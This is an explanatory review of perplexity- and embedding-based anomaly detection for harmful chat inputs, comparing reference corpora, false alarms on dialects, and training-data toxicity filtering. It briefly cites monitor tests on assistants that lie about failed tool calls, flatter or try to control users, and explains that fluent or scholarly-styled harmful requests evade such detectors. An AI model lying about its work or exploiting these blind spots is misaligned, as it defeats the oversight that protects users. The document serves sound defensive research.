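# Using distance from curated training text to detect harmful inputs to language models

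## What it means for an input to be unlike the training text

Developers train a language model to predict text, using a large body of writing, and it can then assign a probability to any passage. The more a passage resembles the training text, the higher its probability tends to be. People who run chat assistants can use this as a safety check. They measure how far each incoming message is from text they regard as ordinary, and they block or inspect the furthest ones, hoping that the harmful messages will be among them.

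How well distance from the training text can identify harmful inputs depends largely on what that text contains. Some developers train models on selected sources such as encyclopedias and scientific papers. A model trained that way may give a racist insult a very low probability, which could help detect it. However, because the model saw few insults in training, it may also be worse at telling an insult from any other odd sentence.

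### How a model assigns probabilities

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gives the example of "building", which can be a single token, while the same word with its final g dropped may break into three. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. After "The cat sat on the", a model might put 0.3 on "mat", 0.1 on "floor" and less than a millionth on "parliament" (the numbers are invented). The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

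P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ is the first token, x_T is the last, and the bar means "given". Long passages have tiny products regardless of topic, so detectors usually use an average per token. The most common such measure is *perplexity*, which rises as the tokens become less probable.

Training ties a model's next-token probabilities to a particular body of text. At each position in that text, an algorithm adjusts the model to give a little more probability to the token that came next. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the other tokens together get a little less. After billions of adjustments, the model gives high probability to continuations that were common in the training text and low probability to the tokens needed for an unfamiliar spelling, idiom or subject. Researchers say that such unfamiliar text "surprises" the model, meaning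 only that its probability is low.

Text unlike the training text tends to have higher perplexity, but there are exceptions. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) found that repetition makes a strange text look likely, presumably because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Yang machine-translated English passages into other languages and found that the French versions had only 0.64 times the per-token perplexity of the originals, and the Khmer versions 0.24 times, though Khmer is surely much rarer than English in those models' training text. The likely explanation is that tokenizers split Khmer script into small fragments, many of which are almost completely predictable from the fragment before.

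Instead of using probability, a detector can measure unlikeness by the distance between *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those with similar meanings lie close together. The two measures can disagree sharply. Yang compared passages in Standard American English with versions that a rule-based program had rewritten into other dialects. The embeddings of the rewritten passages kept a similarity above 0.98 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated documents in a companion test scored about 0.41. But per-token perplexity tripled for African American Vernacular English and rose 4.9-fold for Singapore English. (Deleting 15% of the characters at random raised it 12.5-fold.) A perplexity detector would therefore treat the Singapore English version as strange even though its embedding is nearly the same as the original's.

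### The vocabulary of detection

An input is *in-distribution* if it is like the text a model or detector was trained on, and *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike that text. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a cooking recipe sent to a model trained to summarise news articles. The recipe is out-of-distribution even though there is nothing wrong with it.

The *reference corpus* is the text that a detector treats as normal. A *curated corpus* is text that someone has selected for quality or safety, such as an encyclopedia, scientific papers or filtered web pages. The reference corpus can be a curated corpus, but it can also be more ordinary text. For example, *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions to chat assistants.

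An input is unusual only relative to some reference corpus. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) translated harmless English conversations into Swahili and ran them through a monitor that included a distance-based detector. The monitor flagged 98.4% of them. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, the monitor flagged 7.6%.

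An *anomaly detector* flags inputs unlike its reference corpus, and its developers never show it harmful examples. A *guard model* is a classifier trained on examples labelled safe and unsafe. Feng and colleagues summarise the guard model's task as the question "is this safe?" and the detector's as "is this something I've seen before?" On the same Swahili conversations, their guard model alone raised no false alarms.

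Either kind of system gives each input a score and flags the input if the score is above a threshold that the operator sets. *Recall* is the share of harmful inputs that the system flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. If a system receives 200 harmful inputs and 1,000 harmless ones, and flags 150 of the harmful inputs and 30 of the harmless ones, its recall is 75% and its false positive rate is 3%. Lowering the threshold can raise both figures and cannot reduce either, so one figure is not very informative without the other.

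Two other measures avoid this problem. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *FPR@95* is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful inputs. A detector can have a good AUROC but a very poor FPR@95. When Ganguly and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service on a set of hateful and offensive tweets, its AUROC was 0.89, but catching 95% of the tweets would have meant flagging 91% of the safe prompts.

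AUROC can also be used to compare any two bodies of text, harmful or not, and Arora, Huang and He used it to show which kind of difference perplexity detects. They distinguish a *background shift*, in which the style or domain of the text changes, from a *semantic shift*, in which the content that matters for the task changes. They tuned GPT-2, a small model, on short movie reviews, and its perplexity separated reviews of businesses from reviews of movies with an AUROC of 0.987. When they instead tuned GPT-2 on the five most common topics of a news site, its perplexity separated articles on those topics from articles on the other 36 with an AUROC of only 0.602. This is a concern for detecting harmful requests with perplexity, because whether a request is dangerous depends mostly on its content.

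### Four kinds of harmful input

Harmful inputs are a mixed lot, and four kinds of them behave very differently in front of a detector.

Some inputs are unlike the training text because they contain strings of nonsense tokens. An automated attack adds tokens to the end of a request that a model would refuse, then repeatedly swaps those tokens, keeping the swaps that make the model more likely to comply. The resulting string is typically a mix of word fragments, stray brackets, and bits of code. Hardly any reference corpus contains text like it.

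Abusive and hateful text often contains insults, slurs and threats, which are common on parts of the web but rare in an encyclopedia. The detector that Ganguly and colleagues built did very well on one collection of offensive social-media posts, with an FPR@95 of 2.0%. That result calls for a little caution because the safe texts in the comparison were instructions to chat assistants, and a detector could do well largely by telling posts from instructions.

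Other harmful inputs are fluent requests for dangerous help, written in ordinary and often courteous language that may not reveal the harm. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about models' replies, which can be polite and free of profanity while giving detailed instructions for something illegal. Detection results on such requests vary widely. The version of Ganguly and colleagues' detector that reached an FPR@95 of 2.0% on offensive posts had 17.3% on AdvBench and 68.0% on MaliciousInstruct, two sets of harmful requests.

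The last kind is harmful technical text in a scholarly style, such as a recipe for a toxin written like the methods section of a chemistry paper. It has the vocabulary and sentence structure of scientific writing, so it is very typical of a reference corpus made up of scientific papers. There is little evidence on this kind of text. Ganguly and colleagues' benchmarks cover toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards), harms in many languages and field-specific policy violations, but none is a collection of harmful scholarly prose.

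### Unusual inputs and harmful inputs

The method assumes that harmful inputs are unusual. Dorothy Denning applied the same idea to computer security in 1987, when she proposed that intruders could be detected because exploiting a system's weaknesses involves abnormal use. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, pointed out that people who built on her work usually assumed both that attacks are anomalous and that anomalous activity is malicious. Either assumption can be true when the other is false. Gates and Taylor also distinguished *anomalous* from *rare*. An attack can differ from normal traffic and still arrive thousands of times a day.

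Ganguly and colleagues hold that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, because they must depart from natural language to work. That seems right for nonsense strings, but it is hard to see why it should hold for a polite question about poisons.

Crossing usual and unusual with harmless and harmful gives four cases.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | An everyday question, such as how long to boil an egg. The detector lets it through, correctly. | A polite request for dangerous help. The detector lets it through: a missed harm. |
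| **Unusual** | A friendly message in a dialect that is rare in the reference corpus. The detector flags it: a false alarm. | A nonsense string from an automated attack. The detector flags it, correctly. |

The harms missed are mainly in fluent dangerous requests and scholarly technical text. Nonsense strings should fall in the bottom right cell with almost any reference corpus. The position of abusive text depends on the corpus, since it is unusual compared with an encyclopedia but may be normal compared with unfiltered forum posts. Attackers can also deliberately change an input so that it falls in a different cell. Gates and Taylor describe research on intruders who found a detector's blind spots and then altered the attack to fit inside them.

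False alarms cause a different harm, which falls on people who have done nothing wrong. African American English is rare in training text, but more than 30 million people speak it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared real tweets in that dialect with versions in Standard American English. All six models gave the dialect higher perplexity, by factors of roughly 2.4 to 5 (67.7 against 15.5 for Llama-3.1-70B). Another language model wrote the standard versions, which could inflate the gap because machine-written prose may be unusually easy to predict. But Yang found a similar ratio, 2.9, on tweets that human writers had put into standard English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model trained on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. The model's perplexity rose substantially when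 exam-style questions were changed from standard English into dialects, most of all into Singapore English. A perplexity threshold would therefore flag some people more often than others for the way they write.

The columns of the table, like the rows, are not fixed. Gates and Taylor note that a military site might class any file-sharing between users' machines as malicious, while a university regards it as normal. Similarly, a question about drug doses may be routine on a hospital's system and a violation on a homework helper for children, and measuring its distance from the training text can't determine which it is.

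### The appeal of the method

Despite these problems, an anomaly detector is still appealing because it needs no list of known harms. Gates and Taylor observe that a system that matches inputs against past attacks is always late, since somebody must carry out an attack before anyone can write down its signature. Ganguly and colleagues make the same complaint about guard models, whose defenders must keep adding training examples because an attacker needs only one kind of prompt that the examples missed. An anomaly detector needs only ordinary text, which is easy to obtain, and its design doesn't depend on which harms its makers had thought of, so it might catch a new kind of harm.

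Guard models can miss kinds of harm they were not trained on, which is the weakness that measuring distance from training text is supposed to remedy. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on a deliberately narrow set of labelled conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour kept out of the training set, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed software calls. They set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations would be flagged. One guard model, built on the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the sort it had trained on, but its average recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds was 38.8%. Its recall varied widely among those kinds. It caught 82.7% of conversations in which an assistant tried to control the user, but none of those in which the assistant wrote insecure code. Commercial guard models train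 on many more kinds of harm, so they will miss different ones, and perhaps fewer.

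## Choosing the reference text: encyclopedias, scientific papers, web pages or ordinary prompts

Measuring how far an input is from normal text requires first deciding which text is normal. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from work on filtering training data. Companies that train language models start with billions of web pages, many of them junk, and need a way to pick out the good ones that takes little compute. One popular method is to train a small model on Wikipedia, measure the perplexity of every page under it, and keep the pages with low perplexity, which resemble Wikipedia. An anomaly detector could do the same calculation on a chat message, so the pages that these filters kept or threw out give some idea of what a Wikipedia-based detector would let through or flag.

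### Wikipedia as the standard

*CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) described a filter that many later projects copied. The filter was built for Common Crawl, a public archive of automatically collected web pages, and used a separate *5-gram model* trained on Wikipedia for each of 48 languages. A 5-gram model is far simpler than a modern language model. It estimates the probability of a token from how often that token followed the previous four in the training text, with a correction that leaves a little probability for sequences that never occurred there. It is very fast, which mattered because one monthly snapshot of Common Crawl contained about 700 million English pages.

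Wenzek and colleagues then split the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity, which they called the head, middle and tail. Each language needed its own cut-off points. They suspected that the differences came more from the size of each Wikipedia than from the quality of the pages, since the English model had about 45 times as much training text as the Gujarati one. A perplexity threshold that works in one language may therefore be useless in another.

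They aimed to measure quality and tested for quality, not harm. For example, word embeddings trained on the English head solved 77.9% of a set of analogy puzzles, against 62.0% for embeddings trained on the tail. The tail contained pages of keywords, but also good text whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon. They kept the tail because some of it might be useful, but a detector using the same score would flag all of it.

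*AboutMe* (2024) shows in more detail which web pages get high or low perplexity from a Wikipedia model. The researchers collected websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, grouped the sites by topic, and ran ten filters on them, including a Wikipedia perplexity filter. Keeping only the tenth of pages with the lowest perplexity retained 24% of the pages about law and 19% of those about God and church. Removing the tenth with the highest perplexity cut 24% of the pages about women's fashion and 23% of those from online stores. Many of the fashion and store pages were lists of product names and specifications that had probably accompanied pictures.

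Across topics, the Wikipedia perplexity score had a correlation of 0.86 with the score of a program that judges whether a page is in English, but only 0.38 with the score of a classifier trained to tell Wikipedia articles from other web pages. This suggests that perplexity under a 5-gram model depends mostly on whether a page consists of ordinary English sentences, and much less on whether its subject belongs in an encyclopedia.

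### Sexual content and hate speech

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, tested whether perplexity under a Wikipedia-trained model can be used to find harmful pages. They computed the perplexity of 5,835,339 web pages from a late 2020 Common Crawl snapshot and divided the pages by perplexity into three equal groups. They also searched every page for sexual terms and checked it for hate speech using a word list and two trained classifiers: HateSonar, which relies on hand-designed features of the text, and DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts.

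The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last column, calculated from those two, shows the share of all flagged pages that fell in the group least like Wikipedia. If the score were unrelated to the content, that share would be 33%.

| Pages flagged for | Share of the third most like Wikipedia | Share of the third least like Wikipedia | Flagged pages that fell in the least-like third |
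|---|---|---|---|
| Ten or more sexual terms | 0.08% | 1.98% | 90% |
| Three or more sexual terms | 0.42% | 3.11% | 76% |
| Three or more hate terms | 6.19% | 8.26% | 43% |
| Hate speech, by HateSonar | 3.47% | 5.09% | 42% |
| Hate speech, by DELIMIT | 5.77% | 5.66% | 36% |

An operator who flagged the least Wikipedia-like third of the web would catch nine in ten of the heavily sexual pages, but would catch only slightly more hate speech than by flagging pages at random. Even for sexual content, this would be inefficient, because about 98% of the flagged pages contain fewer than ten sexual terms.

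Layout is probably part of the reason the method works so much better on sexual content than on hate speech. A page with ten or more sexual terms is likely to be a list of video titles or search tags, and Wenzek and colleagues had already noticed that lists of keywords get high perplexity whatever their topic. The hate speech was often in full sentences. Luccioni and Viviano report that HateSonar flagged debates about racial supremacy and racially charged conspiracy theories, which use much the same grammar and political vocabulary as an encyclopedia article on racism.

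Averaging also hides a few offensive words in a long page. If a 500-token page contains ten slurs, each a thousand times less probable than the word an encyclopedia would have used, the page's perplexity rises by a factor of 1000^(10/500), or about 15%. This is far less than the tripling that Yang found for African American Vernacular English. In a ten-token message, however, a single slur that improbable would double the perplexity. Slurs may therefore be easier to detect in short chat messages than in web pages, although a harmless rare word would raise a short message's perplexity in the same way.

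The hate speech detectors were also imprecise. Nearly 18% of pages contained at least one term from the hate list, so Luccioni and Viviano required three, and many of the pages that DELIMIT flagged were pornography describing violence against particular ethnic groups. If many of the flagged pages were not hate speech, any true difference between the groups could be larger than the table shows. Still, three detectors built in quite different ways all showed a weak relationship or none.

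### Filtered web pages and books

Filtered web pages are a much broader curated corpus than Wikipedia. A detector that used them as its reference corpus would accept news reports, personal blogs and shop pages, so it should raise fewer false alarms. But the filtering may leave much of the hate speech in. DELIMIT found slightly more hate speech in the third of pages most like Wikipedia than in the web as a whole (5.77% against 5.24%). Using that third as clean text would train the model to treat hate speech as fairly normal.

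Good websites also cover alarming subjects. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) sorted web pages by subject and found that those on "sensitive subjects" were mostly of high quality, because most of them were news articles. A detector should not flag a newspaper's account of a massacre. But if the reference corpus contains many such accounts, a threat that uses the same vocabulary will also look less unusual.

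Books are another common choice, and they make this problem worse. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) used two classifiers to score the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. One measured quality as similarity to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The other measured toxicity, meaning profanity, insults, threats and sexually explicit language. Books scored high for quality but also had substantially more profane, toxic and sexual content than the other sources. Overall, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. This makes sense for novels, where well-edited sentences often describe people swearing at each other or having sex. If a detector used fiction as its reference text, abusive language would be a poor warning sign.

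### Whose writing counts as normal

The choice of reference text also determines whose harmless inputs the detector will flag. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3. It is a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web, and it gives each document a probability of being "high quality". They ran it on 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools.

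Articles from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores, but each effect was modest. With other factors held constant, a school in a wholly rural county scored about 7 percentage points below one in a wholly urban county, and doubling local home values added about one point. All the school and neighbourhood factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much larger effect. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food.

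Opinion pieces that contained "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower, other things being equal. Encyclopedia articles rarely use these words, but people use them all the time when writing to a chat assistant. A detector that used an encyclopedia as its reference text would therefore rate most prompts as somewhat unusual, even harmless ones.

The score also did not indicate whether an article was true, because disinformation can be written in the style of a newspaper. Gururangan and colleagues compared about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable with 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference in scores.

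These results come from a classifier, and given the low correlation in *AboutMe*, a perplexity filter might not behave identically. But the same study found that both methods tended to give worse scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations. So occupation, as well as dialect, may affect how often a detector based on polished text raises false alarms.

### Scientific text

A reference corpus of scientific papers seems attractive because journals publish few insults and little pornography. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking KenLM*, compared such a corpus with Wikipedia as a standard for choosing web pages. They trained a small model, like those in *CCNet*, on 600,000 samples from scientific papers and a collection of textbooks, and used it to rank 211 million web pages that another program had already rated for educational value. The 30% of pages with the lowest perplexity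 under this model included 71% of the pages rated educational, compared with 55% for a Wikipedia model.

The science model was thus better at finding educational pages, as expected given that it had learned from textbooks, but it was less good at rejecting other pages. It let through a rambling personal anecdote and an advertisement for online casinos. Kim and colleagues note that advertisements are usually written politely. They argue that a model trained only on good text learns nothing specific about bad text, so it gives low perplexity to anything that shares the surface patterns of good writing.

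To fix this, Kim and colleagues trained a second model on tweets and spam, and subtracted its perplexity score (with a smaller weight) from the first model's score. A page then ranked as bad if it was unlike science or like spam. Averaged over two cut-offs, the share of educational pages kept rose from 81% to 89%. The share fell to 87% when they added hate speech and profanity to the second model's training text. They think offensive writing is too different from typical web pages to help sort them. This result concerns educational value, though, and a filter for abuse might well benefit from the same data.

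The main weakness of scientific text as a reference is that harmful writing can share its style. A detector based on scientific papers would very likely give a higher score to a teenager's request for chemistry homework help in lower-case slang than to a toxin recipe that reads like a methods section, even though the recipe is the harmful one.

Using an encyclopedia as the reference text would not fix this. The quality classifier in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, whose reference text was largely encyclopedic and literary, gave low scores to medical papers, other academic writing and computer code. A detector based on Wikipedia might similarly flag the toxin recipe, but it would also flag many harmless papers. A dangerous procedure may differ from a safe one only in the name of one compound, and changing a few tokens has little effect on a score averaged over hundreds.

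### Using harmful text as the reference

Harmful text can resemble good text, so another option is to use harmful text as the reference. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, trained a small model only on harmful web pages, mostly pornography, and flagged pages with *low* perplexity, because those resembled the harmful examples. The pages came from OSCAR, a large public corpus drawn from Common Crawl, where some pages were already labelled "adult".

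The best version reached a macro F1 of 99% on the test set. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged pages that are harmful, and the macro version averages the F1 for harmful pages with the F1 for harmless ones. More training data made a large difference. An earlier model trained on 2,634 pages reached only 78% on its validation data, while the final one was trained on 23,702 pages.

There are two reasons to distrust the 99%. First, the harmful test pages came from OSCAR, while the harmless documents came from parts of the Pile that are not web crawls, such as Wikipedia, emails and video subtitles. A detector could score very well by telling web pages from other documents. Second, the best perplexity threshold was 13.51, which is remarkably low for a model of this type. This suggests that many harmful test pages repeated long stretches of the training pages almost word for word, perhaps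 because adult sites reuse the same templates.

Jansen and colleagues also ran the detector on two whole files of OSCAR pages, only one of which had supplied pages for training, and compared its flags with the existing labels. In their table of results, the columns for false positives and false negatives appear to be swapped. For the unseen file of 119,280 pages, the table lists 4 true positives, 27 false positives and 1,225 false negatives, which would mean that the detector flagged only 31 pages. But they report elsewhere that it flags about 1% of OSCAR, which would be roughly 1,200 pages, and they describe the 1,225 as harmful pages that the existing labels had missed.

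On that reading, the unseen file contained 31 labelled pages and the detector found 4 of them, a recall of 13%. In the file that had supplied training pages, it found all 28 labelled pages. It also flagged 1,225 unlabelled pages in the unseen file, and the paper does not report how many of these were harmful. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge the low recall. They suggest that the detector had learned the kinds of harmful content in the first 900 files of the corpus, where all the training pages came from, and that later files contained other kinds.

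*OSCAR 23.01* (2023) reverses the usual method. It includes perplexity scores for its documents from a model trained on adult content, so a low score suggests adult content, and users can decide how to use the scores. That seems reasonable for sorting pornography, which is plentiful and repetitive. As a defence against harmful prompts, however, the reversed method gives up the main attraction of anomaly detection, the ability to catch new kinds of harm, because these will have high perplexity and pass as safe.

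### System logs, where normal is easier to define

Perplexity works better when normal activity is narrow and repetitive. Computer logs are a good example because programs write them in fixed formats. In *Beyond Heavy Log Curation*, Otsu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on log entries from normal use and flagged new entries that had high perplexity. They also gave the model a summary of recent entries and, because attacks tend to come in bursts, smoothed the scores over time.

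Otsu and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of logs containing simulated intrusions, with little cleaning of the data beforehand. The average AUROC was 0.93, against 0.68 for an earlier system that measured how far each entry's embedding was from normal ones. Both averages are somewhat inflated because, where an AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that normal entries looked stranger than attacks, they reversed the score before averaging. An operator could not do that without knowing in advance which entries were attacks. Without the reversals, the averages are about 0.88 and 0.64.

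The new system needed this correction on one of the ten sets, where its true AUROC was 0.25. That set contained many harmless entries of a kind that appeared in none of the other sets. Otsu and colleagues describe this as a gap between "anomaly" and "attack", and warn that a software update or a change in workload could cause the same problem.

The attacks in this benchmark were also unusually easy to recognise. Every malicious entry contained at least one of three strings that do not occur in normal entries, such as the file name "payload.exe". A polite request for dangerous help contains no such string. Harmless chat messages are also harder to recognise, because they include poems, tax questions, broken code and jokes in dozens of languages. If one batch of unfamiliar but harmless entries can defeat a detector on machine-written logs, a detector for a chat assistant will probably have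 the same problem, because users send unfamiliar but harmless messages every day.

### What to choose for prompts

No published study, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to test how well a model trained only on an encyclopedia or only on scientific papers detects harmful prompts. The filtering studies score web pages, mostly for quality.

The closest case is *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), a study of automatically generated prompts meant to draw toxic replies from chat models. The researchers scored those prompts with a 5-gram model trained on novels. They chose novels because large language models also learn from slang, code and other languages, which can make their perplexity a less reliable measure of good English. But they used the score only to check that the prompts were fluent. They wanted harmful prompts with low perplexity, as would an attacker trying to get past a perplexity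 detector.

Ganguly and colleagues instead built their reference corpus from ordinary prompts. This removes the mismatch between articles and chat messages but not the difficulty with polite requests. A later section examines this approach in detail.

The table below compares the candidate reference texts. Where no test exists, including for most entries about chat messages, the entries are predictions based on the reference text's style and content.

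| Reference text | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Likely to flag wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | Nonsense strings; pages packed with sexual terms | Hate speech in full sentences; polite requests for dangerous help | Chatty writing, dialect, product lists, specialist jargon |
| Scientific papers and textbooks | Nonsense strings; short, crude abuse | Harmful technical text; politely written scams | Slang, casual questions |
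| Filtered web pages | Nonsense strings | Hate speech that passed the filter; threats in the vocabulary of news reports | Dialects and languages that are rare on the chosen pages |
| Novels | Nonsense strings | Profanity, threats and sexual content | Program code, technical writing, lists |
| Ordinary prompts | Nonsense strings; many offensive posts | Polite requests for dangerous help | Harmless messages in languages missing from the sample |
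| Harmful web pages, flagging low perplexity | Pages very like the examples | Any kind of harm missing from the examples | Harmless pages with similar wording, such as sexual health advice |
| Logs of normal computer use | Unfamiliar commands, addresses and file names | Intruders who imitate routine activity | Software updates and new kinds of work |

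## Does leaving harmful text out of training make it more surprising to the model?

A company that trains a language model on curated text can use that model's own perplexity as the warning signal, so it does not need a separate small model to score inputs. If the company has removed abuse from the training text, the model should give abuse a lower probability, which should make it easier to flag.

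High perplexity on harmful text is not enough, however. If curation doubled the perplexity of every input, the operator would have to double the threshold too, and the detector would flag exactly the same inputs as before. Curation helps only if perplexity rises by a larger factor on harmful text than on harmless text, so that this ratio grows:

perplexity on harmful text / perplexity on harmless text = exp(L_harmful − L_harmless)

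Here L is the *loss*, the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so adding 0.7 to the loss roughly doubles the perplexity.

### The gap before any filtering

Models trained on ordinary web text already give toxic comments much higher perplexity than encyclopedia articles. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) scored seven open models on Wikipedia text and on Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw dataset that people had labelled toxic. The last column below shows the perplexity on toxic comments divided by the perplexity on Wikipedia text.

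| Model | Wikipedia text | Toxic comments | Insults | Threats | Toxic ÷ Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 29.1 | 195.6 | 204.6 | 110.5 | 6.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.0 | 171.0 | 190.5 | 92.4 | 19.0 |
| Falcon-40B | 7.4 | 152.2 | 163.5 | 94.3 | 20.6 |
| MPT-7B | 6.0 | 197.3 | 222.4 | 104.7 | 32.9 |
| MPT-30B | 5.7 | 184.8 | 189.4 | 131.9 | 32.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.2 | 167.6 | 182.3 | 106.2 | 27.0 |
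| Llama 2 (7B) | 6.0 | 56.7 | 87.2 | 73.7 | 9.5 |

These ratios can't be attributed to toxicity, because the two kinds of text also differ in style. Encyclopedia articles are long, formal and carefully edited, while comments are short, hasty and full of typos. A fair comparison would use harmless comments from the same discussions, which the table doesn't include. The differences between models also come mostly from their perplexity on Wikipedia text. MPT-7B's is about a fifth of GPT2-XL's, but the two models have almost the same perplexity on toxic comments.

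Threats had the lowest perplexity of the six kinds of toxic comment in every model except Llama 2, probably because people can write a threat entirely in common words, whereas insults and obscenities often involve slang and creative spelling. A perplexity detector would therefore tend to rank threats as the least suspicious of these comments, though they may be the most serious.

Length alone can have a large effect on perplexity, because a model has little context for predicting the first tokens of a text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code. It includes three collections with a lot of hate speech: 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, the social network Gab, and a group of masculinist forums called the Manosphere. Perplexity on these collections closely tracked average document length. It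 was high on Gab's short posts and lower on the other two, where each document was a long thread. Magnusson and colleagues concluded that the differences probably had little to do with the type of toxicity.

When harmful and harmless text come from the same source, the gap is much smaller. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of filtered web pages. They scored other C4 pages for toxicity with Perspective, a widely used classifier that estimates the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The model's perplexity, converted from the loss, was 10.0 on pages with a toxicity score below 0.1 and 13.7 on pages that scored 0.5 or more. The ratio is 1.4, compared with 7 to 33 in the table above.

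The 1.4 may be too low for short messages, where a few insults count for more. The makers of C4 had also deleted pages containing words from a list of insults and slurs. Even so, the same model had a perplexity of 17.6 on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. A detector using this model would have treated encyclopedia articles as more suspicious than toxic web pages. (WikiText has odd spacing around punctuation, which may have inflated the figure.)

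Llama 2 is the exception in the first table, with a perplexity on toxic comments about a third of the others'. Its training text may have contained more abuse. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) concluded from developers' disclosures that Meta had apparently not filtered that text for toxicity. But 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic by Perspective's standard, compared with 0.6% in C4, and GPT2-XL still has one of the highest perplexities on toxic comments. Llama 2's training text may also have included copies of the Jigsaw comments. Comparing finished models can't settle this because they differ in too many ways, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that change only the filter.

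### Filtering the training text

Welbl and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They made three filtered versions of C4 by removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and trained a new model on each version for the same number of steps. They also trained a smaller model (417 million parameters) on the unfiltered text. The table gives their results as perplexities. "Clean" pages scored below 0.1 for toxicity and "toxic" pages scored 0.5 or more.

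| Training text | Documents kept | Clean pages | Toxic pages | Toxic ÷ clean | WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 100% | 10.0 | 13.7 | 1.4 | 17.6 |
| Nothing above 0.2 | 85% | 10.3 | 23.6 | 2.3 | 18.7 |
| Nothing above 0.1 | 57% | 10.2 | 26.6 | 2.6 | 19.5 |
| Nothing above 0.05 | 22% | 11.8 | 33.8 | 2.9 | 23.1 |
| Unfiltered, smaller model | 100% | 12.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 24.3 |

Filtering widened the perplexity gap between toxic and clean pages. The strictest filter multiplied perplexity by about 2.5 on toxic pages and by 1.2 on clean ones. Even the mildest filter was enough to raise the perplexity of toxic pages above that of Wikipedia articles, which is the order a detector needs.

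The smaller model is a control for general quality, since training on less varied text makes a model worse overall, and that alone might have widened the gap. The smaller model was about as poor overall as the one trained with the strictest filter, but its ratio was still 1.4.

The mildest filter produced about 70% of the total widening of the loss gap and raised perplexity on clean pages by only 3%. Stricter filters harmed performance more. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% without filtering to 48.5% with the mildest filter and 34.9% with the strictest, which was below the smaller model's 41.9%.

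Two features of the design limit how far the result generalizes. The experiment used Perspective scores both to filter the training documents and to label the test pages, so it shows a wider gap for text that Perspective scores as toxic, including any text it scores wrongly. The filters also removed far more than abuse. The mildest one removed 15% of C4, although only 0.6% of the documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity. Some of the effect may therefore come from losing borderline pages, such as angry but legitimate arguments, and the experiment did not include a model trained with only the worst 0.6% removed.

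How much a wider gap helps a detector depends on how much individual pages vary, and Welbl and colleagues report only averages. As an illustration, suppose that the loss per page follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, s, for clean and toxic pages. Then

AUROC = Φ(D / (s√2))

where D is the difference in average loss and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difference was 0.32 without filtering and 1.05 with the strictest filter. If s were 0.5, the AUROC would rise from 0.67 to 0.93. If s were 1, it would rise only from 0.59 to 0.77. Both values of s are invented, but they show that the same filter could produce a good detector or a mediocre one.

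Soldaini and colleagues ran a similar experiment while building Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens. They trained two simple classifiers on the Jigsaw comments, one for hateful text and one for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" text, and removed individual sentences that scored above a threshold. A lenient threshold removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the content, and a strict one removed 29.1% to 34.9%. They then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens of the remaining text.

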